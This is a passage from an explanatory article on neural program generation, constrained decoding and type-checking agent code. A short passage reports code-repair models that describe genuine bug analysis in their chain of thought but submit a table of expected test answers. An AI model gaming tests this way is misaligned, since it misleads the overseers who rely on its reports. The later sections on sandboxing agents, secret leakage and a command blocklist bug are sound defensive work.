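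Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that does not need the solution in advance. It proposes a calculation for each vector, changes a number in the question and checks whether the vector's top number changes as the calculation predicts. For the board problem, this would mean changing the difference in the question from 2 to 4 and checking that an 8 in the vectors becomes a 6. In the most readable model, the method found a verified chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. They say that a verified chain is a plausible hypothesis about how the model reached its answer and does not show that the model used those steps.

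### A visible pattern may not explain the answer

Information can be present in a vector without having much effect on the answer. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear map that recovered much of the content of written reasoning steps from latent vectors. They concluded that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Moving the vectors from one problem into another changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for moving a written chain. The 2.5% result is weak evidence for their claim that they had successfully transferred a plan. Small edits designed to push the model towards a particular answer changed up to 24.1% of answers, so the vectors had some influence.

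Aswal and colleagues tested two well-known interpretations of latent reasoning, that Coconut searches a graph by considering several routes at once and gradually settling on those that lead to the target, and that CODI uses its vectors as a scratchpad for intermediate results. They trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned placeholder tokens. The control could not feed a vector from one step into the next, yet it showed the same apparent search pattern. On arithmetic, its placeholders contained recognisable intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did.

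They also measured accuracy after removing the latent steps altogether:

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

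Coconut's apparent search made almost no difference to its accuracy on the graph task. Similarly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models almost always gave the same answers on two logic datasets without any latent steps. When they trained models on the same data to answer with or without latent steps, the advantage of latent reasoning on those datasets nearly vanished, so it had probably come from the training. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI needed their latent steps, but the version of Coconut with mixed stages did better without them.

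Removing the steps is an imperfect test, because a model may fall back on another way of reaching the answer. Aswal and colleagues found that strongly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's vectors could change its answers even on the graph task. They therefore call latent thoughts "hidden computation, not hidden explanation" and treat their influence as a matter of degree.

The order of latent steps is also an unreliable guide to which steps affect which. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent step at a time to zero. This changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers, or more, for several models on GSM8K, and mostly less than 10% on commonsense questions. The effects often skipped neighbouring steps and appeared much later, while in written chains they mostly passed from one step to the next. In a program, the text shows these connections.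 For example, `short` appears again in the last line of the board program, so a reader can see where its value is used.

The vectors do have structure. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) found that CODI's vectors settle towards a stable state from step to step, while Coconut's spread apart. This describes how the vectors move but not what any of them stands for. All the models in these intervention studies were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning without written solutions to imitate.

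### Soft execution

Some older systems fall between running a definite program and computing with hidden vectors. They have named operations, like a program, but pass weights from one operation to the next. Liang and colleagues chose not to use this soft execution on Freebase.

Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Programmer*, used it to answer questions about tables. At each step, their network assigns one set of probabilities to the operations, such as sum, count and greater than, and another to the columns. During training it doesn't choose among them. It runs every operation and adds up the results, weighted by those probabilities. For a numerical answer, the formula is

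```
answer_t = α(count) · count_t + α(difference) · difference_t
           + Σ_j α(column j) · α(sum) · sum_t[j]
```

where each α is a probability. Take a table with one column that lists two boards of length 4 and 6. The sum is 10 and the count is 2. If the network gives sum a probability of 0.7 and count 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. This is neither the total length nor the number of boards, and no program made from these operations would return it. Rows have weights too, so if the network selects one board with weight 0.9 and the other with weight 0.5, the count is 1.4.

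Every step is smooth, so raising the probability of sum from 0.70 to 0.71 moves the result from 7.6 to 7.68. This gives the training software the gradient that the Neural Symbolic Machine's interpreter could not provide. But the system must run every operation on every column at every step.

After training, Neural Programmer switches to hard choices, using only the most probable operation and column. One test question asks for the sum of column H over the rows where column C is greater than 50.32 and column E is less than 20.21. The network chose "greater" on C, "lesser" on E, "and", and then "sum" on H. These choices form a four-step program with definite results. Neelakantan and colleagues inspected such programs by hand to confirm that the network had solved the simplest questions properly.

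Neural Programmer answered at least 99% of questions correctly on tables with up to ten columns, although all the questions came from templates. With varied wording, accuracy fell to 89% on five columns. The fixed operations also made the system robust to larger numbers. On an easier version of the task, a conventional network's accuracy fell from almost 80% with numbers between −10 and 10 to 30% with numbers between −50 and 50. Neural Programmer solved that task completely, and its discrete choices do not depend on the size of the numbers. Real questions were much harder. In *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016), a single model scored 34.2% on WikiTableQuestions, about 12 points below the later successor to the Neural Symbolic Machine.

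Dynamic module networks stay soft even when answering. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, built them for questions about images and geography. One network picks a layout, and the system then assembles small neural networks, or modules, to match. For "What cities are in Georgia?", the layout is

```
(and find[city] (relate[in] lookup[Georgia]))
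```

This is written like a Lisp program, but its modules pass each other sets of weights over all the places in the database, or over the pixels of an image. Suppose `find[city]` gives Atlanta a weight of 0.6 and Savannah 0.3, and the `relate` module gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The `and` module multiplies the weights to get 0.30 and 0.12. An earlier version of the system, described in *Neural Module Networks* (2015), already used weights like these for nearly all of its combining.

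If w is the image or database, the probability of an answer is Σ_z p(z | x) · p_z(y | w). The question affects the answer only through the layout, as in a system with an interpreter, but p_z is learned. A reader can see that the layout contains `find[city]` and where the weights fall, but training determined what that module responds to. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the behaviour of their primitive functions "is itself unknown". `Hop`, by contrast, has a one-line definition that applies to every entity in Freebase. Both designs stop the question from bypassing the program, but only the interpreter also gives each instruction a fixed meaning.

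### Writing a program or writing the output

Most of these systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the program contributes. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) compares two nearly identical networks, one that writes a program and one that writes the output directly. The task came from FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column after the user types a few examples.

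If the examples turn January into jan, February into feb and March into mar, the system should turn April into apr. A suitable program is `ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1,3))`, which takes the first three characters and puts them in lower case. Ordinary software then runs the program on April. A network that predicts the output directly instead receives April together with the examples and writes a, p and r one character at a time, and any rule it has inferred stays in its hidden activations.

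Both networks learned from examples made by running random programs on random text. The test was 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets, each with ten examples. The networks were given four examples and had to produce the outputs for the other six. A task counted as solved only if all six outputs were exactly right. The program-writing network solved 81% of the tasks and the direct network 53%.

Most of this gap came from the ability to check programs. The program-writing network proposed up to 100 candidates, and the software ran each one on the four known examples and rejected any that gave a wrong output. When the network could propose only one program, it did about as well as the direct network. The direct network gained nothing from a wider search, because it produced no explicit rule to test on the known examples. Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Neuro-Symbolic Program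 Synthesis*, had already cited the difficulty of interpreting or verifying a mapping inside a network as a reason to generate programs.

With a stronger network, 1,000 candidates and a check on unfinished programs, Devlin and colleagues solved 92% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the earlier system by Parisotto and colleagues. Excel's hand-built FlashFill also scored 92%, but its developers had used the same tasks to build it. When the examples contained typos, FlashFill fell to 6%, while the neural system scored 80%. The neural system tolerated messy input because a network chose the program, even though the program itself ran by exact rules.

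The strict scoring favours programs. A single program handles all six inputs, so it tends to get them all right or all wrong, and fewer than 10% of tasks were partly right. The direct network treats each input as a separate problem, and 33% of its tasks were partly right. If it got each output right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right only about 74% of the time.

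These partial successes don't count under the strict measure, but they do when each output is scored separately. The direct network came closer to program writing on that second measure, and Devlin and colleagues describe this as the strength of the direct approach. Program writing still scored 10 percentage points higher. A program helps most when someone wants to fill a whole column and trust every row, and less when they want suggestions for one cell at a time.

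### Where the advantage stops

A program that passed the four known examples could still fail on some of the other six. `SubStr(1,3)` and a rule that copies everything up to the first space give the same output for "Ann Lee" and "Bob Ray", but not for "Steve Green". Running the programs on the known examples cannot show which rule the user intended.

The same limit appears in the formula. An interpreter determines the term 1[exec(z, D) = y], and people can inspect, repeat and predict that part of the process. A neural network computes the other term, p(z | x), through hidden computation, so the shortcuts that affect chains of thought can also affect the choice of program. In one of their training tasks, Jia and colleagues asked models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing a set of visible tests. They were looking for cases where a model describes a genuine analysis of the bug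 in its chain of thought and then submits a table of the expected answers. Someone who reads the code can see the table, which is an advantage over having only the chain, but can't tell from the code why the model chose to cheat.

The formula also assumes that the program contains only ordinary code and that the interpreter's result is the final answer. If the program calls another neural network, or if the model rewrites the result in its reply, the calculation must again include a learned probability.

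## Restricting each token by grammar and type

Ruling out invalid programs while the network is still writing can improve its choice of program. Code assistance did this for the four functions of the Neural Symbolic Machine, and constrained decoding can do the same for much larger languages, such as SQL for database queries or TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types.

### The decoding loop

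*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser as the checker. The parser takes the grammar and the text so far, and returns the tokens that may come next. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, add a type checker. Their loop works like this:

1. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token.
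2. The software draws one token according to those probabilities.
3. The software adds this token provisionally, and the checker determines whether the longer text could still grow into a valid program.
4. If it could, the software keeps the token and returns to step 1.
5. If not, the software sets that token's probability to zero, scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again, and draws another token. It does not need to run the network again.

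The network can also produce a marker that ends the program. The software accepts this marker only when the program is complete and valid.

Many systems instead use masking, which checks the whole vocabulary at every step and removes invalid tokens before drawing one. Both methods sample from the same distribution, but masking is slow when each check takes a long time. When Mündler and colleagues tried it with their type checker, every task ran past a five-minute limit. Drawing a token before checking it was much faster because the checker usually accepted the first one drawn (99.4% of the time with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model). For grammars, *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) makes masking faster by working out in advance how the model's tokens can combine into the grammar's symbols.

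The loop requires no retraining, but it needs the model's full list of probabilities for the next token. In 2025, commercial services returned only the chosen tokens, although some providers had built constraints into their systems to guarantee valid JSON.

If the checker accepts only partial programs that have a valid completion, every program the model finishes is valid. This guarantee doesn't cover programs the model never finishes, or valid programs that compute the wrong thing. For example, the board program that returns 7 would pass the check at every token.

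### Why an unfinished program is harder to check

An ordinary parser or type checker determines whether a text is a valid program. The loop needs to know whether some continuation would make it one. If L is the set of valid programs, the checker has to recognise the set of their beginnings, or prefixes:

```
L_prefix = { s | there is a text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }
```

Two of the faulty lines from the board problem show the difference. Python's parser rejects `short = (total - diff / 2`, but a prefix checker has to accept it because a closing bracket could come next. The checker must then block the word `return` until the model closes the bracket. The model could still make `return short + "2"` valid by continuing the line with `.count("2")`, which counts how often 2 occurs in the text and gives a number, so the checker has to allow `"2"` and can only prevent the line from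 ending there.

A grammar can check brackets but not types, because it doesn't track which variables a program has defined or what they contain. Mündler and colleagues give the example of an unfinished TypeScript call, `parseInt(num`, where `parseInt` expects text but `num` is a number.

| Possible continuation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| `;` | End the statement inside an open bracket |
| `ber` | Turn `num` into `number`, a variable that does not exist |
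| `()` | Call a number as if it were a function |
| `, 10)` | Pass a number where `parseInt` expects text |
| `.toString()` | Convert the number to text, which is valid |

A grammar alone rules out only the semicolon. Without type constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program failed to compile. With type constraints, it wrote `.toString()`.

The checker is a prefix automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads the program one character at a time. Each state records the current position in the syntax, the variables defined so far with their types, and the type that the current expression must have. Mündler and colleagues built the automaton so that every state it can reach can lead to a finished program. A text is therefore an acceptable prefix if the automaton has at least one possible state after reading it.

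The automaton checks whether `num` can become text by searching a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations. From "number", the arrow for `.toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text". Because this route exists, the automaton allows `.toString`.

The search could go on forever, because some operations produce ever more complicated types, such as functions that return functions that return numbers. Mündler and colleagues therefore skip types more complicated than both the starting type and the goal, unless they contain a basic type the search has not yet reached. The search remains sound, meaning that it finds only routes that exist, but it is incomplete, so it can miss an unusual route and block a valid program.

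Type rules can also force a model to write more. In one task, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing if the loop never found one. The checker did not allow the function to end after the loop, so the model added `return 1`.

This checker has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with more than 427,000 in the official TypeScript compiler. The checker leaves out many features of the language, including user-defined classes, most imports, and calls to functions defined later in the program.

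### A gain for TypeScript

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with automatic tests. On average, about 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and the rest were syntax errors. When the models wrote programs from a description, type constraints reduced the number that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Perfect syntax constraints would have reduced it by only 9.0% and 4.8%.

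The effect on correct answers was much smaller. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The relative gain was 37% when the models had to repair programs that had failed to compile, a task on which they did poorly without constraints. The constraints increased the median time per task by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

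Many of the remaining compilation errors came from programs that never finished. In one case, CodeLlama 34B began to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such operation. The checker blocked the call, so the model wrote `.toString()` instead and then added one valid text operation after another until it ran out of tokens.

### How masking changes the probabilities

The CodeLlama example points to a weakness in the loop. The checker considers whether a valid completion exists, but not how likely the model is to write one. For a program so far s and a possible next token t, masking uses the probability

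```
q(t | s) = p(t | s) · 1[s + t has a valid completion] / Z
```

where p is the model's own probability and Z is the total probability of all the tokens that pass. What one would ideally want is the model's own distribution over whole programs, restricted to the valid ones:

```
p(y | valid) = p(y) · 1[y is valid] / Σ_y′ p(y′) · 1[y′ is valid]
```

To draw from this distribution one token at a time, the software would have to use

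```
p(t | s, valid) ∝ p(t | s) · P(valid | s + t)
```

Here P(valid | s + t) is the probability that the model, continuing from s + t without constraints, would produce a valid program. Masking treats this probability as 1 whenever it is above zero.

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9 and token B has 0.1, but only 1% of what the model would write after A is valid, while everything it would write after B is valid. Both tokens pass the check, so with masking the model picks A 90% of the time. Weighting each token by the chance that what follows is valid gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B, so A should come up only 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, of the time. Once A is picked, masking leaves only programs that the model would almost never have written.

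Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, adapt an even smaller example from earlier work. A grammar accepts the 17 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that either begin with 1 or contain only zeros. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, each string should come up 1/17 of the time. With masking, 00000 comes up half the time, because after an initial 0 the mask allows only zeros.

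The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes whole programs freely and the software discards the invalid ones. This gives exactly the right distribution, but it takes about nine attempts per valid program in the A and B example, and many more if valid programs are rarer.

Grammar-aligned decoding uses an algorithm called ASAp, which records which beginnings led to dead ends and gives them less weight in later samples. After enough attempts through A, it lowers the probability of A towards the correct 8%. The distortion still affects the first few programs.

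Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial programs side by side. At each step, it multiplies a partial program's weight by the share of the model's probability that passed the check. From time to time, it copies programs with high weights and drops those with low ones. Suppose it starts with 1,000 partial programs of weight 1, 900 beginning with A and 100 with B, and the next check removes 99% of the probability after A but none after B. The A programs then have a total weight of 9 and the B programs 100, so A has the correct share, 9/109. The method is less reliable with few partial programs, or when dead ends appear long after the choices that led to them. It also has to run the network on many partial programs to produce one finished program.

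Özgü and colleagues try to avoid these drawbacks by estimating P(valid | s + t) in advance. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 outputs freely and recorded whether each one parsed. They then trained SHIM, a small statistical model, to predict this from the parser's current state, the partly written word and the next token. During decoding, the software multiplies the probability of each allowed token by SHIM's prediction.

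The researchers tested SHIM on 14 small grammars for operations on bits, using a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the distance from the correct distribution with the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. It averaged about 0.16 for masking and 0.04 for the simpler of the two full versions of SHIM, which was also slightly faster than masking. ASAp averaged 0.35 and did worse than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, even though its purpose is to correct the distortion that masking causes. This is probably because the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, and it needs many samples to converge. The result is therefore better evidence of how much computation ASAp needs than of how accurate it can become. With a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output.

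These corrections restore the model's relative probabilities among valid programs, but they don't make a program correct. If the model gives the wrong formula for the longer board a higher probability than the right one, it will still do so.

### When the checker rejects valid programs

Masking distorts the model's probabilities even when the checker is perfect. An incomplete checker makes this worse by blocking programs the language allows. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They define alignment as the overlap between the programs a model is likely to write, the valid programs of the language, and the programs the checker accepts.

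They used the same TypeScript checker as Mündler and colleagues and the same six models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each model attempted the 159 HumanEval tasks ten times with constraints and ten times without, at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls randomness, and at a low temperature the software nearly always takes the most probable token. The smallest Gemma model and Qwen also attempted 390 MBPP tasks in the same way. The models wrote about 104,000 programs in total, each limited to 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

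The unconstrained models solved more tasks in every comparison, and all but two of the differences were statistically significant. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them. On MBPP, it solved 79.5% without constraints and 70.1% with them. The smallest Gemma model solved 35.7% of HumanEval tasks without constraints and 32.0% with them, and 50.4% and 44.9% of MBPP tasks, respectively.

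Constraints did not reliably increase the share of programs that compiled. The share rose for CodeLlama and, at higher temperatures, for the smallest Gemma model, but Qwen's share on HumanEval at the lowest temperature fell from 98.1% to 90.9%. Part of the reason is that some constrained programs ran out of time or tokens, which almost never happened without constraints. But this affected only 3.5% of Qwen's programs in that setting, so it can explain at most about a third of the 10-point drop in solved tasks. The checker also crashed in some cases, which is a fault of this software, not of constrained decoding in general.

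Biagiola and colleagues tested how often the checker wrongly rejects code, using 4,231 HumanEval programs that the smallest Gemma model had written without constraints and that the official compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

One of these programs had to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. The model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows but the checker does not support. When the model wrote under constraints, the checker accepted the letters `is`, because they could begin the name of an existing function, and then blocked `isPalindrome`. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote a helper function, `isN`, which the program never used. The result compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, after being forced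 into `isNaN`, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit.

This is the A and B example in a real program. The checker accepts the letters `is` but blocks most of what the model is likely to write after them. If the checker had rejected `is`, the model might have put the test directly into the loop.

Biagiola and colleagues also calculated the probability the model assigned to each finished program. At the lowest temperature, constrained programs were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks and more probable on 2%. Where both methods produced a correct program, the probabilities were almost the same. This fits their explanation that constraints do harm by pushing the model into code it would otherwise rarely write.

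### Why the two studies disagree

Mündler and colleagues found that type constraints improved every model, while Biagiola and colleagues found that the same checker made them worse. The main difference is when they applied the constraints. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write freely, and generated another program under constraints only if the first failed to compile. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the beginning.

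Both groups ran HumanEval at a temperature of 1, so their results can be compared. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests.

| Model | No constraints | Constraints only after a failure | No constraints (repeat study) | Constraints every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
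| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

Constraints that apply only after a program fails to compile cannot break one that already works. The call to `isPalindrome` would have compiled, so the checker would never have processed it. A program that fails to compile is already unusable, so even a poor correction cannot make it worse.

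Mündler and colleagues disclose this procedure and justify it as a way to imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript. The reasoning is sound for programs that compile, because a complete checker would accept each of their tokens and leave them unchanged. But because of this procedure, their results do not show what happens when the existing checker is used on every program. They also did not report how often a second attempt without constraints would have succeeded, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

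The two sets of results are therefore compatible. With an incomplete checker, it is better to let the model write freely, compile the program, and use constraints only if compilation fails.

### A complete checker

If incompleteness is the problem, a complete checker should help or at least do no harm. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple configuration file format (a typical line is `port = 8080`) whose grammar is small enough for a checker to cover fully. They gave three models 100 tasks, ten times each, then removed one feature at a time from the grammar. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the expected file.

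| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Dotted keys forbidden | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Space before `=` forbidden | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 40% of its unconstrained files were invalid. It made no difference to the largest model, which made syntax errors in only 0.2% of cases, excluding timeouts. The benefit of syntax constraints therefore seems to shrink as models improve, at least for a format as common as TOML.

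Forbidding the space before an equals sign had a far greater effect than forbidding comments. The space is optional in TOML and has no meaning, but without it the largest model's score fell by 97% because nearly all its attempts ran out of time or tokens. Biagiola and colleagues conclude that models attach meaning even to spacing. A simpler explanation is that models put a space before almost every equals sign but seldom need a comment in these tasks. Either way, designers of a checker need to test how often the model uses a feature before leaving it out, because the feature's importance to the language does not show how much harm the omission will do.

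Biagiola and colleagues recommend making a checker sound first and then reducing its incompleteness, because only a sound checker guarantees valid programs. Their results could support the opposite order. The TOML grammar, which is complete but not sound because it allows files that define the same key twice, helped two of the three models. The TypeScript checker, which is nearly sound but incomplete, hurt all six. An ordinary type checker can also find mistakes that a lenient checker allowed once the program is finished, but nobody sees the good programs that a strict checker blocks. This comparison is rough because the two checkers were used for different languages and tasks.

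### Training models to work with types

Researchers can change the model instead of the checker. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model and Qwen2.5 32B with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each program that the TypeScript checker accepted and 0 otherwise. They trained on the tasks where the checker had accepted fewer than 10% of a model's programs. Afterwards, the checker accepted 92% of the programs that the models wrote freely for HumanEval, up from 72%.

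This recovered some of the loss for Qwen. Its constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without constraints. For Gemma, the two scores ended up about equal, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The reward did not depend on whether a program was correct, so the model could earn it with code like the `isNaN` example. The training tasks were also part of the final test, so the results may be better than they would be on new tasks.

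*GrammarRL* (2026) applies the constraints during training. The model writes candidates under a grammar, and training updates it according to a reward for each complete output. In the A and B example, a model trained this way could learn to avoid A if the programs that follow it tend to score badly. This addresses the distortion without calculating the correct probabilities, a calculation that *GrammarRL* describes as generally impractical.

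Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TyFlow*, go further and change what the model writes. They argue that rejecting bad tokens does not teach a model anything about types. In their system, the model writes a series of decisions that build a program and a proof of its type-correctness at the same time. This works because each typing rule also fixes part of the program's structure. For example, suppose that the task is to define a function that returns a true-or-false value unchanged, and then to apply it to `true`:

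| Decision | Program so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a function to an argument | `□ □` | A function, and an argument of the type it accepts |
| Define a function of x | `(x → □) □` | The function's result, and the argument |
| Use the variable x | `(x → x) □` | An argument that is true or false |
| Write `true` | `(x → x) true` | Nothing |

After each decision, the software works out what is still missing and gives the model the required type and the variables it can use, so the model doesn't have to recover this information from the whole program. Huang and colleagues prove that every finished series of decisions produces a well-typed program, and that every well-typed program can be produced this way. Both results apply to the typing rules they implemented, which cover only part of Java.

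The tests covered Java and SuFu, a little-used functional language, and used two models, with 220 million and 2 billion parameters. On SuFu, the smaller model's first answer was correct 37.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for an ordinary version that wrote plain code. The share of its programs that failed to compile fell from 83.1% to zero. The SuFu test had only about 58 tasks, so the improvement was eight more correct answers. On Java, the smaller model improved from 10.4% to 11.9%, or roughly one task, and the larger one from 17.9% to 23.2%.

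Huang and colleagues also compared their method with rejection sampling, which reached 31.0% on SuFu and brought no improvement on Java. Rejection sampling discards whole invalid programs, which keeps the model's preferences among the valid ones. Masking changes those preferences, as the A and B example shows, so rejection sampling is not equivalent to constrained decoding, although Huang and colleagues treat it as such. Their experiment therefore does not show how their method compares with masking.

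On SuFu, the smaller model did worse when asked to write its type reasoning before or after the code than when it combined the two. Its first answer was correct 31.0% of the time with the reasoning first and 29.3% with the code first, and more than half of the programs still failed to compile. Combining code and reasoning also took 410 tokens on average instead of 752.

It is less clear how much the model learned about types. Huang and colleagues kept the new way of writing programs but switched off all the checks that conventional software made on the model's decisions. The smaller model's first answers then scored 24.1% on SuFu, the same as the ordinary version's, and 74.3% of its programs failed to compile. Checking the structure of each decision raised the score to 27.6%, and rejecting decisions that broke a typing rule raised it to 37.9%.

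## Type-checking a finished program before it runs

A checker can also accept or reject the whole program after the model has finished writing it. This avoids steering the model into code it would rarely write, and an ordinary compiler can do the checking. The type constraints in the last section were meant to produce programs that compile, but a compiler checking a finished program can also limit what the program may do, such as which files it reads and where it sends their contents.

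The result of a type check depends only on the program's text, so it is the same whether the author was a careful engineer, an error-prone model or a model following an attacker's instructions. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for agents that extend their own software, lists proof-carrying code among the forerunners of this approach. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof about its behaviour, and the recipient has to trust only the small checker that verifies the proof.

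### A restricted version of Python

The simplest method is to forbid anything that looks dangerous. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, describe an agent called DrugClaw that answers questions about medicines. For each lookup in a drug database, a model writes a short Python program, and the program has to follow three rules:

- It may not contain any of nine kinds of syntax, including `while` loops, class definitions and global variables.
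- It may import only four standard modules, which handle JSON data, mathematics, text patterns and statistics.
- It may use only listed built-in functions, such as `len` and `sorted`. The list leaves out `open`, which opens files, and `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code.

The board program would pass, since it contains only assignments and arithmetic.

Python needs further protection because a program can use the special attributes of a harmless object to reach the software that is running it. DrugClaw blocks access to these attributes and stops any program that runs too long. The time limit matters even without `while` loops, because the rules still allow a function to call itself. The checks rejected fewer than 1% of programs, and the time limit stopped fewer than 0.5% of lookups. In either case, DrugClaw runs a standard lookup instead.

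This works for short database lookups, but the rules can only forbid `open` for all files or allow it for all files. Rules that match the text of commands can also miss forbidden commands. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a March 2026 bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that caused it to check only the first of several chained commands against the list of forbidden ones.

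A list of allowed actions cannot prevent a leak that consists entirely of allowed actions. For example, an agent may need to read a confidential contract and also to send text to the company that hosts its model. A list that allows both actions also lets the agent leak the contract to that company. To prevent this, the checker has to follow what the program does with the contract after reading it.

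### Permissions recorded in types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that checks a finished program before it runs, using the type checker of Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language. TACIT relies on capabilities, which are values a program must hold to perform an action. To write to a file, for example, a program needs the value that stands for that file, and it cannot forge that value.

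Scala has an experimental feature, capture checking, that records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use:

| Type | What the function may do |
|---|---|
| `String -> String` | Take text and return text, using no capabilities |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | Take text and use the file `f`, returning nothing of interest |
| `String => String` | Take text and return text, using any capabilities |

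The names in braces are the function's capture set. A function with an empty set is pure, so it can calculate a result but cannot print, write to a file or send anything over a network. Roughly, a function with capture set C can be used where the program expects capture set D only if C ⊆ D. The compiler works out C from the function's body, so a model cannot hide a capability by leaving it out of the type.

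TACIT uses this rule to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a directory that the user has marked as classified, it receives the text inside a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. The agent has no function for taking the text out. It can only use `map`, which applies a function to the contents and puts the result in a new wrapper:

```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Here T is the type of the contents and U is the type of the result. The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. Suppose that `secret` is a wrapped API key, a password that lets software use an online service. The compiler accepts this snippet, which removes any surrounding spaces and changes the letters to capitals:

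```
secret.map(key => key.trim.toUpperCase)
```

It rejects this one, which tries to print the key:

```
secret.map(key => println(key))
```

The function in the accepted snippet has the type `String -> String`, with an empty capture set. Printing requires a capability for output, `io`, so the function in the rejected snippet has the type `String ->{io} Unit`. Since `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set and {io} is not a subset of {}, the compiler reports a type mismatch. It does so whether the print call was meant to steal the key or just to check the model's work. In the tests by Odersky and colleagues, agents wrote snippets much like the rejected one and others that tried to write secrets to a file from inside `map`.

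An agent can still work with a secret it cannot read. If it prints a wrapped value, the hosted model gets back only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real contents on a separate channel. The agent's program can also pass a wrapped document, such as a contract, to a second, trusted model on the user's own computer, which returns a wrapped summary, so the hosted model never receives the document.

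Programs access ordinary files through temporary permissions. A program calls `requestFileSystem` with a directory, such as `/data`, and a block of code. The block receives a capability for that directory, which expires when the block ends. If the program tries to open a file outside the directory, the library stops it at run time. The compiler rejects a block that returns a function for reading a file later, because that function's type includes the block's capability, and the type of the block's result cannot refer to something that exists only inside the block. A block can return the text of an ordinary file, because text cannot be used to open anything. Network access and external commands work the same way, with lists of allowed hosts and commands.

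### Submit, compile, run or retry

The agent itself doesn't have to be written in Scala. It sends code to TACIT as it would send a request to any other tool, and each snippet goes through the same cycle:

1. The agent submits a snippet.
2. The Scala compiler checks its types and capabilities.
3. If the check fails, none of the snippet runs. The agent receives the compiler's error messages and can submit a corrected version.
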